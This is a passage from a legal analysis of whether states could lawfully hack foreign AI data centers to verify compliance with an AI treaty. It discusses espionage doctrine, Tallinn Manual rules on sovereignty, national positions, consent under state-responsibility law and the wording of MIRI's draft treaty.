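For hacking, the more serious difficulty is the claim that the spy's government has acted on foreign territory. Wright had in mind people and aircraft that crossed a border. Remote hackers do not cross a border in person, and states disagree about whether the hackers' software crosses it for them. Stone wrote in 1962, with reconnaissance from space in mind, that territorial sovereignty "in the old sense of full psychological sacrosanctity" was gone. He found no sufficient ground for saying that international law did not permit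 state-authorised espionage in peacetime.

### Outside the law altogether

In *The Unresolved Equation of Espionage and International Law*, A. John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, argued that espionage is neither legal nor illegal. International law assumes good faith and the peaceful settlement of disputes, whereas espionage depends on treachery and deceit, and he thought no theory could reconcile them. He believed scholars on both sides of the debate were wasting their time and advised them to move on to other projects.

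In a 2015 article that Lubin quotes, Ashley Deeks argues that states have not regulated spying because they concluded that leaving it unregulated brought large benefits and few drawbacks.

In theory, this differs from the *Lotus* argument, under which spying is lawful, because Radsan reaches no legal verdict. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. For example, Liu (2023), in *A Meta-Critique of Frontier Scholarships on the Laws of Peacetime Espionage*, places the *Lotus* principle under the heading that espionage is neither legal nor illegal "but per se permissible".

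Radsan's position is flawed because general rules of international law bind spies even if no rules deal specifically with spying. Sovereignty and diplomatic law apply to whatever a state does, and the Leiden post calls it a "fiction" that international law and espionage do not interact. The position also would not help a government defend its spying under a treaty like SALT. If the treaty requires verification to be lawful, a party can't meet that requirement by arguing that its conduct is neither lawful nor unlawful.

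### Tolerated because it helps states cooperate

In *Tolerance of International Espionage*, Baker (2003) uses functionalism to explain why states that punish spies still tolerate spying. Functionalism is the theory of international relations that governments cooperate on practical matters because they can't provide for their own people alone.

Baker argues that a government will not risk a security agreement unless it expects to catch cheating, and that the methods treaties provide are not good enough. A host can prepare for an inspection when it knows the date. India hid its preparations for a nuclear test because it knew when satellites would pass. Satellites also can't see inside closed buildings or show what leaders intend. In Baker's view, spying fills these gaps by letting governments check one another's assurances before trusting them. It can also make a treaty workable when politicians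 at home will accept only weak official monitoring, because the real checking can happen in secret.

He concludes that international law neither endorses nor prohibits espionage, but preserves it as a tool of cooperation. Endorsing it would clash with national laws against spying, and banning it would deprive states of the warning they need to defend themselves, such as the warning American spying provided before and during the Cuban missile crisis.

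Baker's theory is the most favorable to hacking as a way to check compliance with an AI treaty. However, the usefulness of spying explains why states tolerate it but doesn't make it lawful, since a government may put up with a useful but unlawful act for years and still keep its right to complain.

Baker also offers little evidence. North Korea revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2002, eight years after agreeing to a freeze, and he suggests that effective espionage might have exposed it in time for a settlement. That is possible, but he names no treaty that a government signed because it could rely on its spies.

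Baker distinguishes espionage from verification, which complicates the case for counting hacking as national technical means. He defines espionage as deceitful collection by humans without the target's permission, and he excludes satellites and aerial reconnaissance, which arms control treaties authorise. Hacking is hard to classify under this definition. It is electronic, like satellite surveillance, but Baker sets electronic methods apart partly because they rarely intrude on territory as much as human spies do, and that is hard to say of software running inside another country's data center. On his theory, states would probably tolerate hacking, but a verification clause would not protect it.

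### Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply existing international law to cyber operations. A group of legal experts wrote its 154 rules, and the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) published it. The manual does not bind governments, and The Cipher Brief describes it as a compilation of expert opinion that is not presented as official.

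Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", but "the method by which it is carried out may do so". An operation is therefore not unlawful just because it is espionage. Most of the experts thought that being espionage does not make an operation lawful either, but a minority thought it excused some cyber operations that would otherwise be unlawful.

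In the experts' own example, an agent secretly enters another country and uses a USB drive to put spyware on its systems. Most of them considered this a violation of sovereignty, because the agent was physically there without consent. They could not agree on whether remote espionage, such as sending the same spyware from abroad, becomes unlawful once it reaches a certain severity. Under the majority's view, a verifier who plugs a device into a server at a foreign AI company would therefore violate sovereignty, but the experts did not settle whether reading the same files from home would be unlawful.

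Lubin criticises the experts for citing only one source, the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, for their claim that custom does not prohibit espionage in itself. He also points out that the cited passage refers to long-standing international norms on the subject. This is a fair criticism of their sourcing, but it does not refute the claim. Sander notes that a legal adviser to the US State Department had also said that custom contains no such prohibition. Still, this evidence is mostly American, while the rule is meant to apply to all states.

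### "Not prohibited" and "consistent with"

The SALT clause required national technical means to operate consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". A defender of hacking can argue that any method the law does not prohibit meets this test. In ordinary English, an act is consistent with a set of principles if it conflicts with none of them, and the clause does not require international law to authorise the methods. The history of satellites supports this reading, since by 1972 both sides accepted that the United States could photograph Soviet missile fields from orbit, although nothing expressly authorised it.

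The words "generally recognized" can also support the argument that remote collection is lawful. If experts and governments cannot agree on whether it violates sovereignty, then arguably no generally recognized principle forbids it.

Simon Chesterman partly supported this view in a 2006 article that Lubin quotes, writing that the SALT provisions "effectively establish a right to collect intelligence" on compliance. In Hohfeld's terms, this was a claim-right, because the other side had a duty not to interfere. The defender would argue that if the clause could create such a right for satellites, the same words in an AI treaty could create one for any form of hacking that no rule forbids.

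But Chesterman's point can also support an argument against hacking. Without a treaty, a state that is spied on may expel the spy, block the signal or clean the network, but under the clause it gives up some of that freedom. If the clause covered every kind of spying that the law merely fails to prohibit, each party would have given up its right to resist all of them, which states that jail foreign spies are unlikely to have intended. It makes more sense if the clause covers methods that both sides accept as lawful, as they accepted satellites. Steven Ratner, in an article summarised by Michigan Law, similarly distinguishes spying that international law explicitly allows, such as checking that states obey treaties, from the routine espionage it only leaves room for.

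The reading also changes who benefits from doubt. Under *Lotus*, the state that objects to spying has to identify the rule that the spy broke, so unsettled law favours the spy. Under the clause, a state that complains of interference is asking for protection and would presumably have to show that its method qualified, so unsettled law works against the hacker. The target can also argue that sovereignty is "generally recognized" because every government recognises it, and that the dispute is only about how it applies to computers.

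The narrower reading is better, mainly because of the duty the clause imposes on the other side. But even on the broader reading, Rule 32 would not be enough to justify American hacking of Chinese data centers under such a clause. The rule would show only that spying is not unlawful in itself, while the clause governs how verification is carried out. China could therefore accept the rule and still object that the intrusion violated its sovereignty.

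## Sovereignty and remote intrusion: the Tallinn Manual and the states

China's objection would raise Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, under which a state "must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State". The rule does not define a violation. The experts tried to define one in their commentary but disagreed.

The experts could adopt a rule only by consensus, so they recorded their disagreements in the commentary. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen, 2017), an article by one of the experts, explains the wording they used there. "A few" experts normally meant one or two, and a view they "acknowledged" was one that none of them held. More than fifty governments, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, commented on the draft at meetings that the Dutch government arranged, but the experts decided the final text.

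### How much harm a violation requires

*Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), by the Tallinn project's director, Michael Schmitt, and its managing editor, Liis Vihul, describes two ways the experts thought a cyber operation could violate sovereignty. One is to interfere with or take over functions that belong only to a government, such as holding elections, collecting taxes or running national defence, even if this causes no damage. The other is to infringe the state's territorial integrity, which the experts judged by where the hacker was and how much harm the operation did.

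A state's agent violates another country's sovereignty by carrying out a cyber operation while physically there without its consent. This is why most of the experts objected to the spy with the USB drive. For remote operations, they reasoned by analogy with physical acts that hackers abroad violate sovereignty if they cause physical damage, or if the victim has to replace hardware to get its systems working again. Schmitt and Vihul write, for example, that the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the studio's main operations, violated American sovereignty if a state was responsible.

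The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether milder effects on how a system functions violate sovereignty. Most thought that copying data from abroad, without any harmful effect, was not a violation. Lawyers call this the de minimis approach, under which an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it has more than trivial harmful effects on the target state's territory.

The opposing view, often called pure sovereignty, is that unauthorised entry alone violates sovereignty. Roguski's *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) defends this view, arguing that if sovereignty includes the exclusive right to decide who enters a territory, any unauthorised presence of a foreign state violates it, whether or not it does harm.

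### The cases behind the rule

The international judgments that both camps cite are about ships, aircraft and a river, not computers. Defenders of espionage rely on one of them, the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, but it also prohibits a state from exercising power of any kind on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* (Spector, 2017) puts this prohibition first in its list of precedents. *Lotus* therefore supports hacking a foreign server only if doing so is not an exercise of power on foreign territory.

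In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters without permission. The case resembles treaty verification in that Britain defended the sweep partly as a way to secure evidence. Schmitt and Vihul stress that the court condemned the sweep as a violation of sovereignty, not as an unlawful intervention or use of force. In 2015 the court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty, and saw no need to decide whether it had also used force.

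The 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment gives more support to the view that harmless spying can be unlawful. The court recognised a duty to respect other states' territorial sovereignty, separate from the bans on force and intervention, and held that unarmed American flights over Nicaragua had breached it, even though such flights damage nothing. Spector adds other acts that violate sovereignty without doing physical harm, such as sending police across a border to question someone, or sending weapons inspectors into a country without its permission. Sending an inspector to a data center without the country's permission would presumably violate its sovereignty too.

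Opponents reply that the court's cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory. That describes the minesweeping well, but not the overflights. A better reply is that in every case a person, ship or aircraft crossed the border. The cases show that a state that physically enters another violates its sovereignty even without causing harm, but they don't settle whether running software on a foreign machine from home counts as entry.

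### Rule or principle

The leading opponents in 2017 were Gary Corn, the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Defense Department lawyer. They argued that sovereignty is a principle underlying binding rules, such as the bans on force and intervention, but is not itself a rule that forbids cyber operations. They also feared that treating it as a rule would hamper espionage and operations against terrorists' servers abroad.

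Schmitt and Vihul answer that sovereignty must be a rule, because the International Court of Justice has decided cases on sovereignty alone. They also accuse Corn and Taylor of inconsistency for accepting that states must consider one another's sovereignty in cyber operations. This second argument is weaker, because a duty to consider sovereignty can fall well short of a prohibition.

Their best policy argument also applies to verification. If the United States may enter foreign servers to fight terrorism, so may China, which defines terrorism much more broadly. A right to hack for verification would have the same problem, because each government would decide for itself what it needed to check.

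The two sides also disagree about how to prove that a customary rule exists. The American lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis objected that the Tallinn experts had derived Rule 4 from a general principle instead of showing that states follow it and regard it as law. Wheatley, in *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning*, accepts that governments' conduct and statements do not establish the rule, but thinks lawyers can still deduce one from what it means to be a sovereign state. His rule is narrower than the experts'. It forbids operations by agents physically present in the state and remote operations that usurp governmental functions, but no other remote operations, even those that interfere with a government's work.

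A state that hacks to verify a treaty risks usurping the host state's governmental functions, because an intelligence service that reads a company's job records to see whether it has exceeded a legal limit is doing roughly what a regulator does. In the 2024 article *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry argues that copying data from a foreign server is an exercise of governmental authority, and notes that the host's own officials would often need a court order to obtain the same data. The Tallinn experts thought that a state enforcing its law needed consent, or a specific legal authority, to reach data on foreign servers that the owner had not made available to people in that state. A government is more exposed to this argument the more firmly it describes its hacking as inspection.

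The best defense of hacking to verify a treaty is that each party has to judge for itself whether the others are complying, and that a hacker who only reads files gives no orders and enforces nothing. This defense is probably good enough for copying files, but it would fail if the hacker also blocked a training run that broke the treaty.

Jensen takes a third position, although he had joined the consensus on Rule 4. He thinks states adapt sovereignty to each domain according to their practical needs. He cites a 1999 assessment by Defense Department lawyers, who noted that states soon accepted satellites passing over any country because the first ones seemed harmless and nobody could interfere with them. Aircraft, however, developed during the First World War, when everyone could see their military uses, and states closed their airspace. Jensen believes that states have so far treated cyberspace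 more permissively than airspace. But hacking resembles aircraft on both of the lawyers' points, because governments already know what an intruder can do and can often throw the intruder out.

### What governments have said

Britain has given the clearest official rejection of a sovereignty rule. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty produced any specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The government repeated this position in 2021 and 2022, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01*, a legal case study that reproduces dozens of national statements. Few other states have taken the same position. Terry notes that Britain had to add a reservation when NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations affirmed sovereignty as a rule.

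The American position is harder to place, but it seems closer to the de minimis approach than to the British view. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that remote operations on computers in another state's territory were not unlawful in themselves, and that this was perhaps clearest where they had no effects or de minimis effects. He warned that a particular act of intelligence collection might still break some other provision of international law. The Defense Department's general counsel said in 2020 that there did not appear to be a rule making every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful. In 2021 the United States repeated Egan's formula but added that a cyber operation could violate international law even if it fell short of force or intervention, which suggests that the bans on force and intervention are not the only relevant limits.

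Several governments have adopted the de minimis approach more openly. Germany stated in 2021 that negligible physical effects and functional impairments below a certain threshold do not by themselves violate territorial sovereignty. New Zealand (2020) and the Czech Republic (2024) also require significant harmful effects. Canada went furthest, saying in 2022 that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty and that even an operation that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system probably does not. The Netherlands endorsed Rule 4 in general terms in 2019 but said its precise limits were not yet settled.

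Other governments object to entry itself. France declared in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty". Iran made a similar statement in 2020, also using "may". Terry reasonably counts both as opponents of a harm threshold, though "may" leaves each government free to overlook a minor intrusion.

China's 2021 statement is ambiguous in much the same way as its declaration on the test-ban treaty. It lists "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state among possible violations, then mentions disruption, damage and the undermining of exclusive sovereign rights. These could be further examples of wrongful acts, or effects that an intrusion must have to be wrongful. The second reading would help a hacker only slightly, since Beijing could say that any covert entry undermines its exclusive rights.

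In 2024 the African Union, on behalf of its 55 member states, stated unambiguously that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, and that the obligation to respect territorial sovereignty has no de minimis threshold. Under this position, copying files from a server in Kenya would violate Kenya's sovereignty even if it didn't disrupt the server. The African Union cited the gap in technical capabilities between states, quoting the *Corfu Channel* judgment to warn that rules permitting such access would in practice "be reserved for the most powerful States". Lubin's argument about fairness starts from the same inequality, but the African Union concludes that the rule should also cover remote spying.

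Austria and Costa Rica take intermediate positions. Austria said in 2024 that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, may violate sovereignty. Costa Rica said in 2023 that cyber espionage may do so in some circumstances, partly because malware inside a system remains a latent threat.

Terry thinks the African position makes the de minimis approach very difficult to defend as customary law. He argues that if the general rule forbids harmless intrusions, as it forbids harmless overflights, then those who want an exception for computers must show that states have accepted one. American officials called the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 a clear violation of sovereignty, without alleging any damage. He also cites China's and Russia's opposition to a provision of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that in some circumstances lets one state reach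 data in another without that state's consent.

Terry argues persuasively that states have not agreed on an exception for espionage. The evidence from the Budapest Convention is indirect, however, because a government can object to foreign police searches and still think that different rules apply to spying. But harmless collection needs no exception if, as Canada maintains, the general rule covers remote acts only when they cause significant harm. Canada says that cyber activities with effects in another state do not amount to physical presence there, whereas Terry holds that the intrusion takes place on the target's territory.

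### Positions from 2025 and 2026

In a study for NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu counted 17 NATO members with their own national positions on the law of cyber operations by early 2026. Another ten were covered only by a November 2024 European Union declaration, and five had said nothing. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, while Estonia has signalled that it will revise its own. These details come from ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* (2026), a trade-press summary of the study.

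Kasper and Veersalu found that most allies would regard substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, as a breach of sovereignty, but not negligible effects. They prefer to decide everything in between case by case. This agreement is useful to a government that wants to copy records quietly from an ally, but an AI treaty would have to deal with a different situation.

There is less agreement beyond NATO. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Cyber Law Toolkit contained 35 national positions in September 2025, along with the common positions of the African Union and the European Union. A UN working group on the security of information technology finished in July 2025 and handed over to a permanent body. The application of international law was among the group's most disputed subjects to the end.

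The Tallinn experts' views may change. The CCDCOE has launched a project for a Tallinn Manual 3.0 and asked specialists to suggest how to revise the rules and commentary in the light of state practice. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for the new edition, which the CCDCOE does not seem to have published yet. The drafters will have far more official statements to work with than their predecessors had in 2016, but those statements conflict on remote collection.

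### Why collection is rarely intervention

The ban on intervention is the only rule below the use of force that Britain accepts as a limit on hacking. An operation breaks the ban only if it concerns matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself and uses coercion. Wheatley explains that lawyers often think of coercion as making a victim act against its will, which is hard to apply to secret hacking because a government cannot give in to an intrusion it does not know about. He thinks coercion can also be understood in ways that include clandestine operations, which matters in cases such as altering a vote count.

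Copying a lab's records would not be coercion even under a generous definition, because it leaves the lab and its government free to act as they had planned. If the spying government later threatened to publish the records unless its rival abandoned a policy, that could be coercion, but the wrongful act would be the threat. The first element, that the matter be internal to the state, would also be in doubt, because a government that has accepted treaty limits on AI training can hardly claim that its compliance concerns no one else. Collection for verification would therefore almost never breach the rule against intervention, and the objection to it has to rest on sovereignty.

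### Three intrusions

Suppose one party to an AI treaty suspects a company in the other of conducting a forbidden training run. It could copy the company's training logs from abroad and then leave the network. It could install an implant, which is software that stays hidden and lets the intruder return, in the program that schedules jobs at a data center. Or it could send an agent into the building to plug in a device. The table shows how the law on sovereignty and intervention would probably treat each option, assuming the servers are in the suspected state and the intruder only collects information.

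| Doctrine | Copying logs from abroad | Lasting implant in the scheduler | Device plugged in on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty as a principle (United Kingdom) | Lawful | Lawful | Disputed |
| De minimis approach (Canada, Germany and others) | Lawful | Depends on the harm | Probably unlawful |
| Wheatley's narrower rule | Lawful, unless it usurps a governmental function | Lawful, unless it usurps a governmental function | Unlawful |
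| Pure sovereignty (African Union, Terry) | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Copying the logs illustrates the dispute most clearly, because the two main camps agree about the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. In principle, it makes no difference that the victim is a private company, since a state's sovereignty covers both private and state infrastructure on its territory. It could matter under some national positions, though. Poland, for instance, gives the theft of public bodies' data as an example of a violation.

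The implant is a harder case. It is much more useful to a verifier than a single theft, because compliance has to be checked month after month. It also gives the intruder a lasting presence in the program that decides which jobs run, and perhaps the ability to cancel or delay them. Under the de minimis approach, this potential does not count until it causes harm, but discovering the implant can lead to harm. Austria gives the example of a foreign ministry that finds a spy in its network and has to shut the whole system down for cleaning, and considers the intrusion a violation. Canada would probably excuse an intrusion that only required reinstalling an operating system, but it also counts unintended consequences and accepts that a series of minor intrusions can add up to a violation.

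If an operator took a 20,000-chip cluster (an illustrative size) offline for three days to remove the implant, it would lose 1.44 million chip-hours. It is unclear whether this loss is more than trivial. The implant's legality would then depend partly on how cautious the victim's engineers were, which the intruder cannot know in advance.

States and the Tallinn experts come closest to agreeing that an operation violates sovereignty when a state's agents plant a device on site. The Czech Republic sided with most of the experts in 2020, when it listed operations by a physically present state organ as violations. Its 2024 list omits them but is not meant to be complete. The British position on such operations is unclear because official statements concern cyber activity, and denying a special rule for networks does not amount to claiming a right to send agents into foreign buildings.

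### Which doctrines would satisfy the SALT wording

If sovereignty is only a principle, copying the logs and using the implant would both meet the SALT condition. Under the de minimis approach, copying would meet it, the implant would meet it only while its effects stayed trivial, and the device on site would probably fail. Wheatley's rule would allow both remote methods if reading a company's records is not a regulator's work. Under pure sovereignty, none of the three would meet the condition.

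This would help the parties only if they shared a doctrine. On the better reading, the clause covers only methods that both sides accept as lawful. Canada and New Zealand could then verify an AI treaty by copying each other's logs, though they have little need to. The United States and China could not, because China's statements lean towards pure sovereignty and the American ones do not. Each government would be sure that its own conduct complied with the same wording, as Washington and Moscow were in 1972 when they disagreed about the width of territorial waters.

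If an AI agreement used the test-ban treaty's wording, which names sovereignty, the verifier could not rely on the British argument. It would have to argue that copying data respects sovereignty, a position that is open to it under the de minimis approach but that the African Union rejects.

If the American government relied on the de minimis approach, it would also have to accept that approach when American companies were the targets. Under it, a Chinese intelligence service that copied training logs from a California laboratory and did no other harm would not have violated American sovereignty. The United States could still prosecute the hackers under its own law, but it could not consistently call the intrusion a breach of the treaty.

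## Whether a treaty could make hacking lawful by consent

The United States and China would not need to agree about sovereignty if each consented to the other's hacking, because a state that agrees to an act can't later call it a violation of its rights. Drafters could also address hacking in ways that fall short of consent, and a government that mistook these for consent might think it had more permission than it did.

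The drafters could leave hacking out of the treaty. General international law would then apply as it would without one, and what that law requires is disputed.

The parties could also tolerate hacking tacitly, each knowing of the other's intrusions and choosing not to object. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), governments that relied on tamper-resistant chips to enforce an AI agreement would still have their intelligence agencies look for violations, partly by trying to penetrate other countries' agencies and militaries. This tolerance would not give either government a right to hack, and either could start objecting at any time.

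A treaty could go further and include a promise not to complain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, includes such a promise for sabotage. It lets parties attack a project to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the attack is measured. A similar promise about intelligence collection would take away the victim's remedies, but the victim could still find the intruders and lock them out.

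A treaty could grant a right of access, with each party consenting in advance to certain intrusions. In Hohfeld's terms, consent alone gives the intruder a liberty. The intruder has a claim-right only if the target must also not interfere, as SALT required for satellites.

| What the treaty does | Is collection lawful between the parties? | Can the target complain? | Can the target remove the intruder? |
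|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hacking out | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves room for tacit toleration | Disputed | Yes, but perhaps not about intrusions it has already accepted | Yes |
| Includes a promise not to complain | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Grants a right of access | Yes, within the agreed limits | Only if the intruder exceeds the limits | Not if the treaty also bans interference |

### How consent works

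The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the rule on consent in Article 20 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under Article 20, if a state validly consents to a particular act, the act is not wrongful towards that state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The underlying obligation remains in force, so if China let American agents into one data center's records, the United States would still have to respect Chinese sovereignty everywhere else, and at that data center once the consent ended.

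Consent makes an act lawful only if the state gives it before or during the act. The Commission treats later approval as waiver or acquiescence, by which the state loses the right to hold the other responsible. If Beijing found an American implant and did not object for years, it might lose its claim over that implant, but Washington could not treat the silence as permission to install another.

Consent must also be clear and freely given, by someone with the authority to give it, and fraud or coercion can invalidate it. The state must actually express its consent, and it is not enough that it would have agreed if asked. But a state can express consent through conduct, as France did in the *Savarkar* case of 1911. British authorities had arrested an Indian prisoner on French soil, and the arbitrators found no violation of French sovereignty because a French gendarme had helped them. Leaving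 a hacker alone is much weaker evidence of consent than helping one, since defenders sometimes watch an intruder for a while to learn what it wants.

In the Commission's example of the limits of consent, a state that lets another's commercial planes cross its airspace has not agreed to planes carrying troops. Similarly, consent to copying a cluster's job records would not extend to copying model weights. But breaking a condition attached to consent does not always exceed the consent. In another of the Commission's examples, a visiting force that fails to pay rent for its facilities acts wrongly but does not become an army of occupation. If a treaty gave hackers thirty days to report what they had copied, a late report would breach the treaty but would not make the original entry unlawful.

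The burden of proof matters most for a vaguely worded treaty. A state that alleges a wrong normally has to prove it, but a state that relies on consent to excuse its conduct has to show that it had consent. If the United States hacked a Chinese data center and its only defence was China's consent, it would therefore need a text in which China clearly consented.

Some acts remain unlawful even with consent. *Consent Precluding State Responsibility* (2008) points to Article 26, under which consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may set it aside. The ban on aggression is the usual example. Copying job records would not breach such a norm, though an armed attack on a data center might.

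### What MIRI's draft treaty would permit

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. It would also put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Article II(17) defines national technical means to include "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification "consistent with this Agreement".

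Article X(1)(b) repeats the SALT formula, with its reference to international law, its non-interference clause and its ban on deliberate concealment. It leaves out SALT's exemption for existing practices, so a company might put its government in breach just by continuing to encrypt its files.

Deciding whether "cyber" in the draft's definition includes intrusion involves circular reasoning. The definition covers cyber capabilities only if their use is consistent with the agreement, which in turn requires their use to be consistent with international law. Under international law, an intrusion that would otherwise violate a state's sovereignty is lawful if that state has consented, and the only sign of consent in the draft is the word "cyber" itself. Reading that word as consent to intrusion therefore assumes that the intrusion is already lawful.

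A broad reading of "cyber" avoids this circularity. On that reading, the parties consented to intrusion when they listed the word, and the reference to international law only rules out other abuses. The draft gives this reading some support. It lists "signals" separately, so "cyber" ought to cover something beyond intercepting communications. Article X also has the United States and China each run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence agencies' current capabilities, and Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they want to avoid hampering those agencies' existing work.

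Hacking could also fill a gap in the draft's inspections. A party can request a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, and the council's only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

Requiring "cyber" collection to be lawful without any help from the definition would also break the circle. On this narrow reading, the word would still cover some useful work, such as scanning the public internet for signs of undeclared servers or measuring traffic from outside a network. The list containing "cyber" ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which suggests collection from a distance rather than entry into a network. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe national technical means as "satellite imagery, signals collection, and other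 remote sensing" and omit cyber. Their appendix on finding hidden chips does not list network intrusion among its methods either, and they warn there that sting operations across borders raise significant sovereignty concerns.

The rules for invited inspectors support the same conclusion. Inspectors who approve a training run may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. Challenge inspections are limited to twenty a year in any one country, and the inspected party must have approved the inspectors. These limits would mean little if the inspecting government could enter the facility's network as often as it liked and copy the files.

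Scher and colleagues were far more explicit about sabotage. Article XII lists cyber operations to sabotage AI development as a permitted measure, requires credible evidence and a public explanation, and has the Executive Council review each attack. Drafters who took that much care over sabotage would probably not have authorised routine intrusion with one word. The narrow reading is odd, though, because a party with credible evidence could disable a data center but might not be allowed to hack into it to gather that evidence.

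The narrow reading is better, mainly because one ambiguous word is not clear consent. But it does not settle much between the United States and China, because "cyber" would then cover the secret copying of logs only if that was already lawful, and the two countries would probably still disagree about whether it was.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) does not resolve the question, since it mentions only the two countries' "own intelligence capabilities". The ambiguity is probably an oversight rather than a compromise like the one over satellites in 1972. The same definition appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer their text as an illustration. Looser uses of "national technical means" are common. For example, *Domestic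 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts "overflight photography" and "intelligence-gathering" among the national technical means of the early 1970s, although the Soviets had singled out the U-2 as unacceptable.

### Two clearer clauses

Negotiators who wanted to permit intrusion could write:

> Each Party consents to the other Party entering, without notice, computer systems on its territory that schedule or record the work of AI chips, to observe or copy records of how many chips each job used, for how long, and for what kind of work. This consent does not cover model weights, training data or personal communications, or any act that alters or disables systems or data.

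Negotiators who wanted to exclude it could write:

> National technical means do not include entering a computer system without its operator's permission. This Agreement neither authorises such entry nor changes the international law that applies to it.

The permissive clause satisfies Article 20, because the consent is clear, comes beforehand and has limits. But hackers rarely reach a scheduler directly. They might start with an employee's laptop, steal a password, and move through several other systems first. The consent doesn't cover those systems, so the intrusion would still be partly unlawful. The drafters could add "and any system necessary to reach them", but this would open nearly the whole company to foreign intruders.

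Limiting the clause to sites the parties have declared would make it easier to accept but much less useful, since declared sites already have inspectors and the worst suspicions concern undeclared ones. The target would also find it hard to check that the intruder had kept to the limits. An account with access to job records may also have access to much else, and a company that discovers the account after six months may not have logs complete enough to show what data was taken.

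The excluding clause leaves companies free to encrypt their files and remove intruders without putting their government in breach. Its second sentence preserves both governments' legal positions. Otherwise, China could argue that the United States had conceded that all intrusion was unlawful. Both governments' spies carry on as before, but without the treaty's protection. The drawback is that, unless the inspection rules change, the treaty provides no lawful way to look when a suspect blocks an inspection.

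A clause excluding hacking is more likely to survive negotiation than one permitting it. China has already objected in writing to espionage as a means of verification, and an American president would struggle to persuade the Senate to give Chinese intelligence a right to enter American companies' networks. Two governments willing to permit hacking could probably also accept an agreed monitoring connection, which would show them the same records without hacking.

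### What two governments cannot settle between them

Consent under Article 20 has effect between states, so it does not change their criminal law. A Chinese officer who copied job records from a company in California would still be committing a crime under American law, even if the treaty allowed the intrusion, unless Congress made an exception. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for changing domestic law to fit a treaty, the 1998 act with which Congress brought American companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That act imposed obligations on companies, but a law allowing treaty hacking would have to excuse foreign intelligence officers from prosecution, and perhaps also any employee who helped them.

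The company might also have a claim against its own government. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could move chips into monitored facilities by using its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, as long as it pays compensation. But a court might not regard letting a foreign service copy trade secrets as a taking, because the company keeps its files and loses only their secrecy. If it did, the loss would be difficult to price. The claimant could also be a university, since MIRI notes that its low threshold of 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab.

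Governments also have obligations to the people whose data sit in these networks. An intruder looking for training records will probably also pick up employees' messages, and perhaps customers' conversations with a chatbot. The International Law Commission notes that individuals cannot waive their rights under human rights treaties, although their free consent may affect how those rights apply. If individuals cannot waive these rights, their government can hardly waive them on their behalf by signing an arms control agreement. States disagree about how far these treaties protect people from foreign surveillance, but a government that consents to it is exposing people on its own territory, where its obligations are clearest.

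Finally, a bilateral treaty cannot bind other states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and the third state must expressly accept any obligation in writing. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. It adds that the rule is not absolute, but there is no obvious exception for verification by hacking.

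The Commission applies the same principle to consent. Its example is the customs union that Germany and Austria proposed in 1931. Germany had promised all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles that it would respect Austria's independence, so Austria's agreement to the union could not have excused Germany for breaking its promise to the others. A modern case might involve a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. China could consent to American agents reading the company's records, but if reading them remotely violates the sovereignty of the state where the servers are, the Americans would need Malaysia's consent too.

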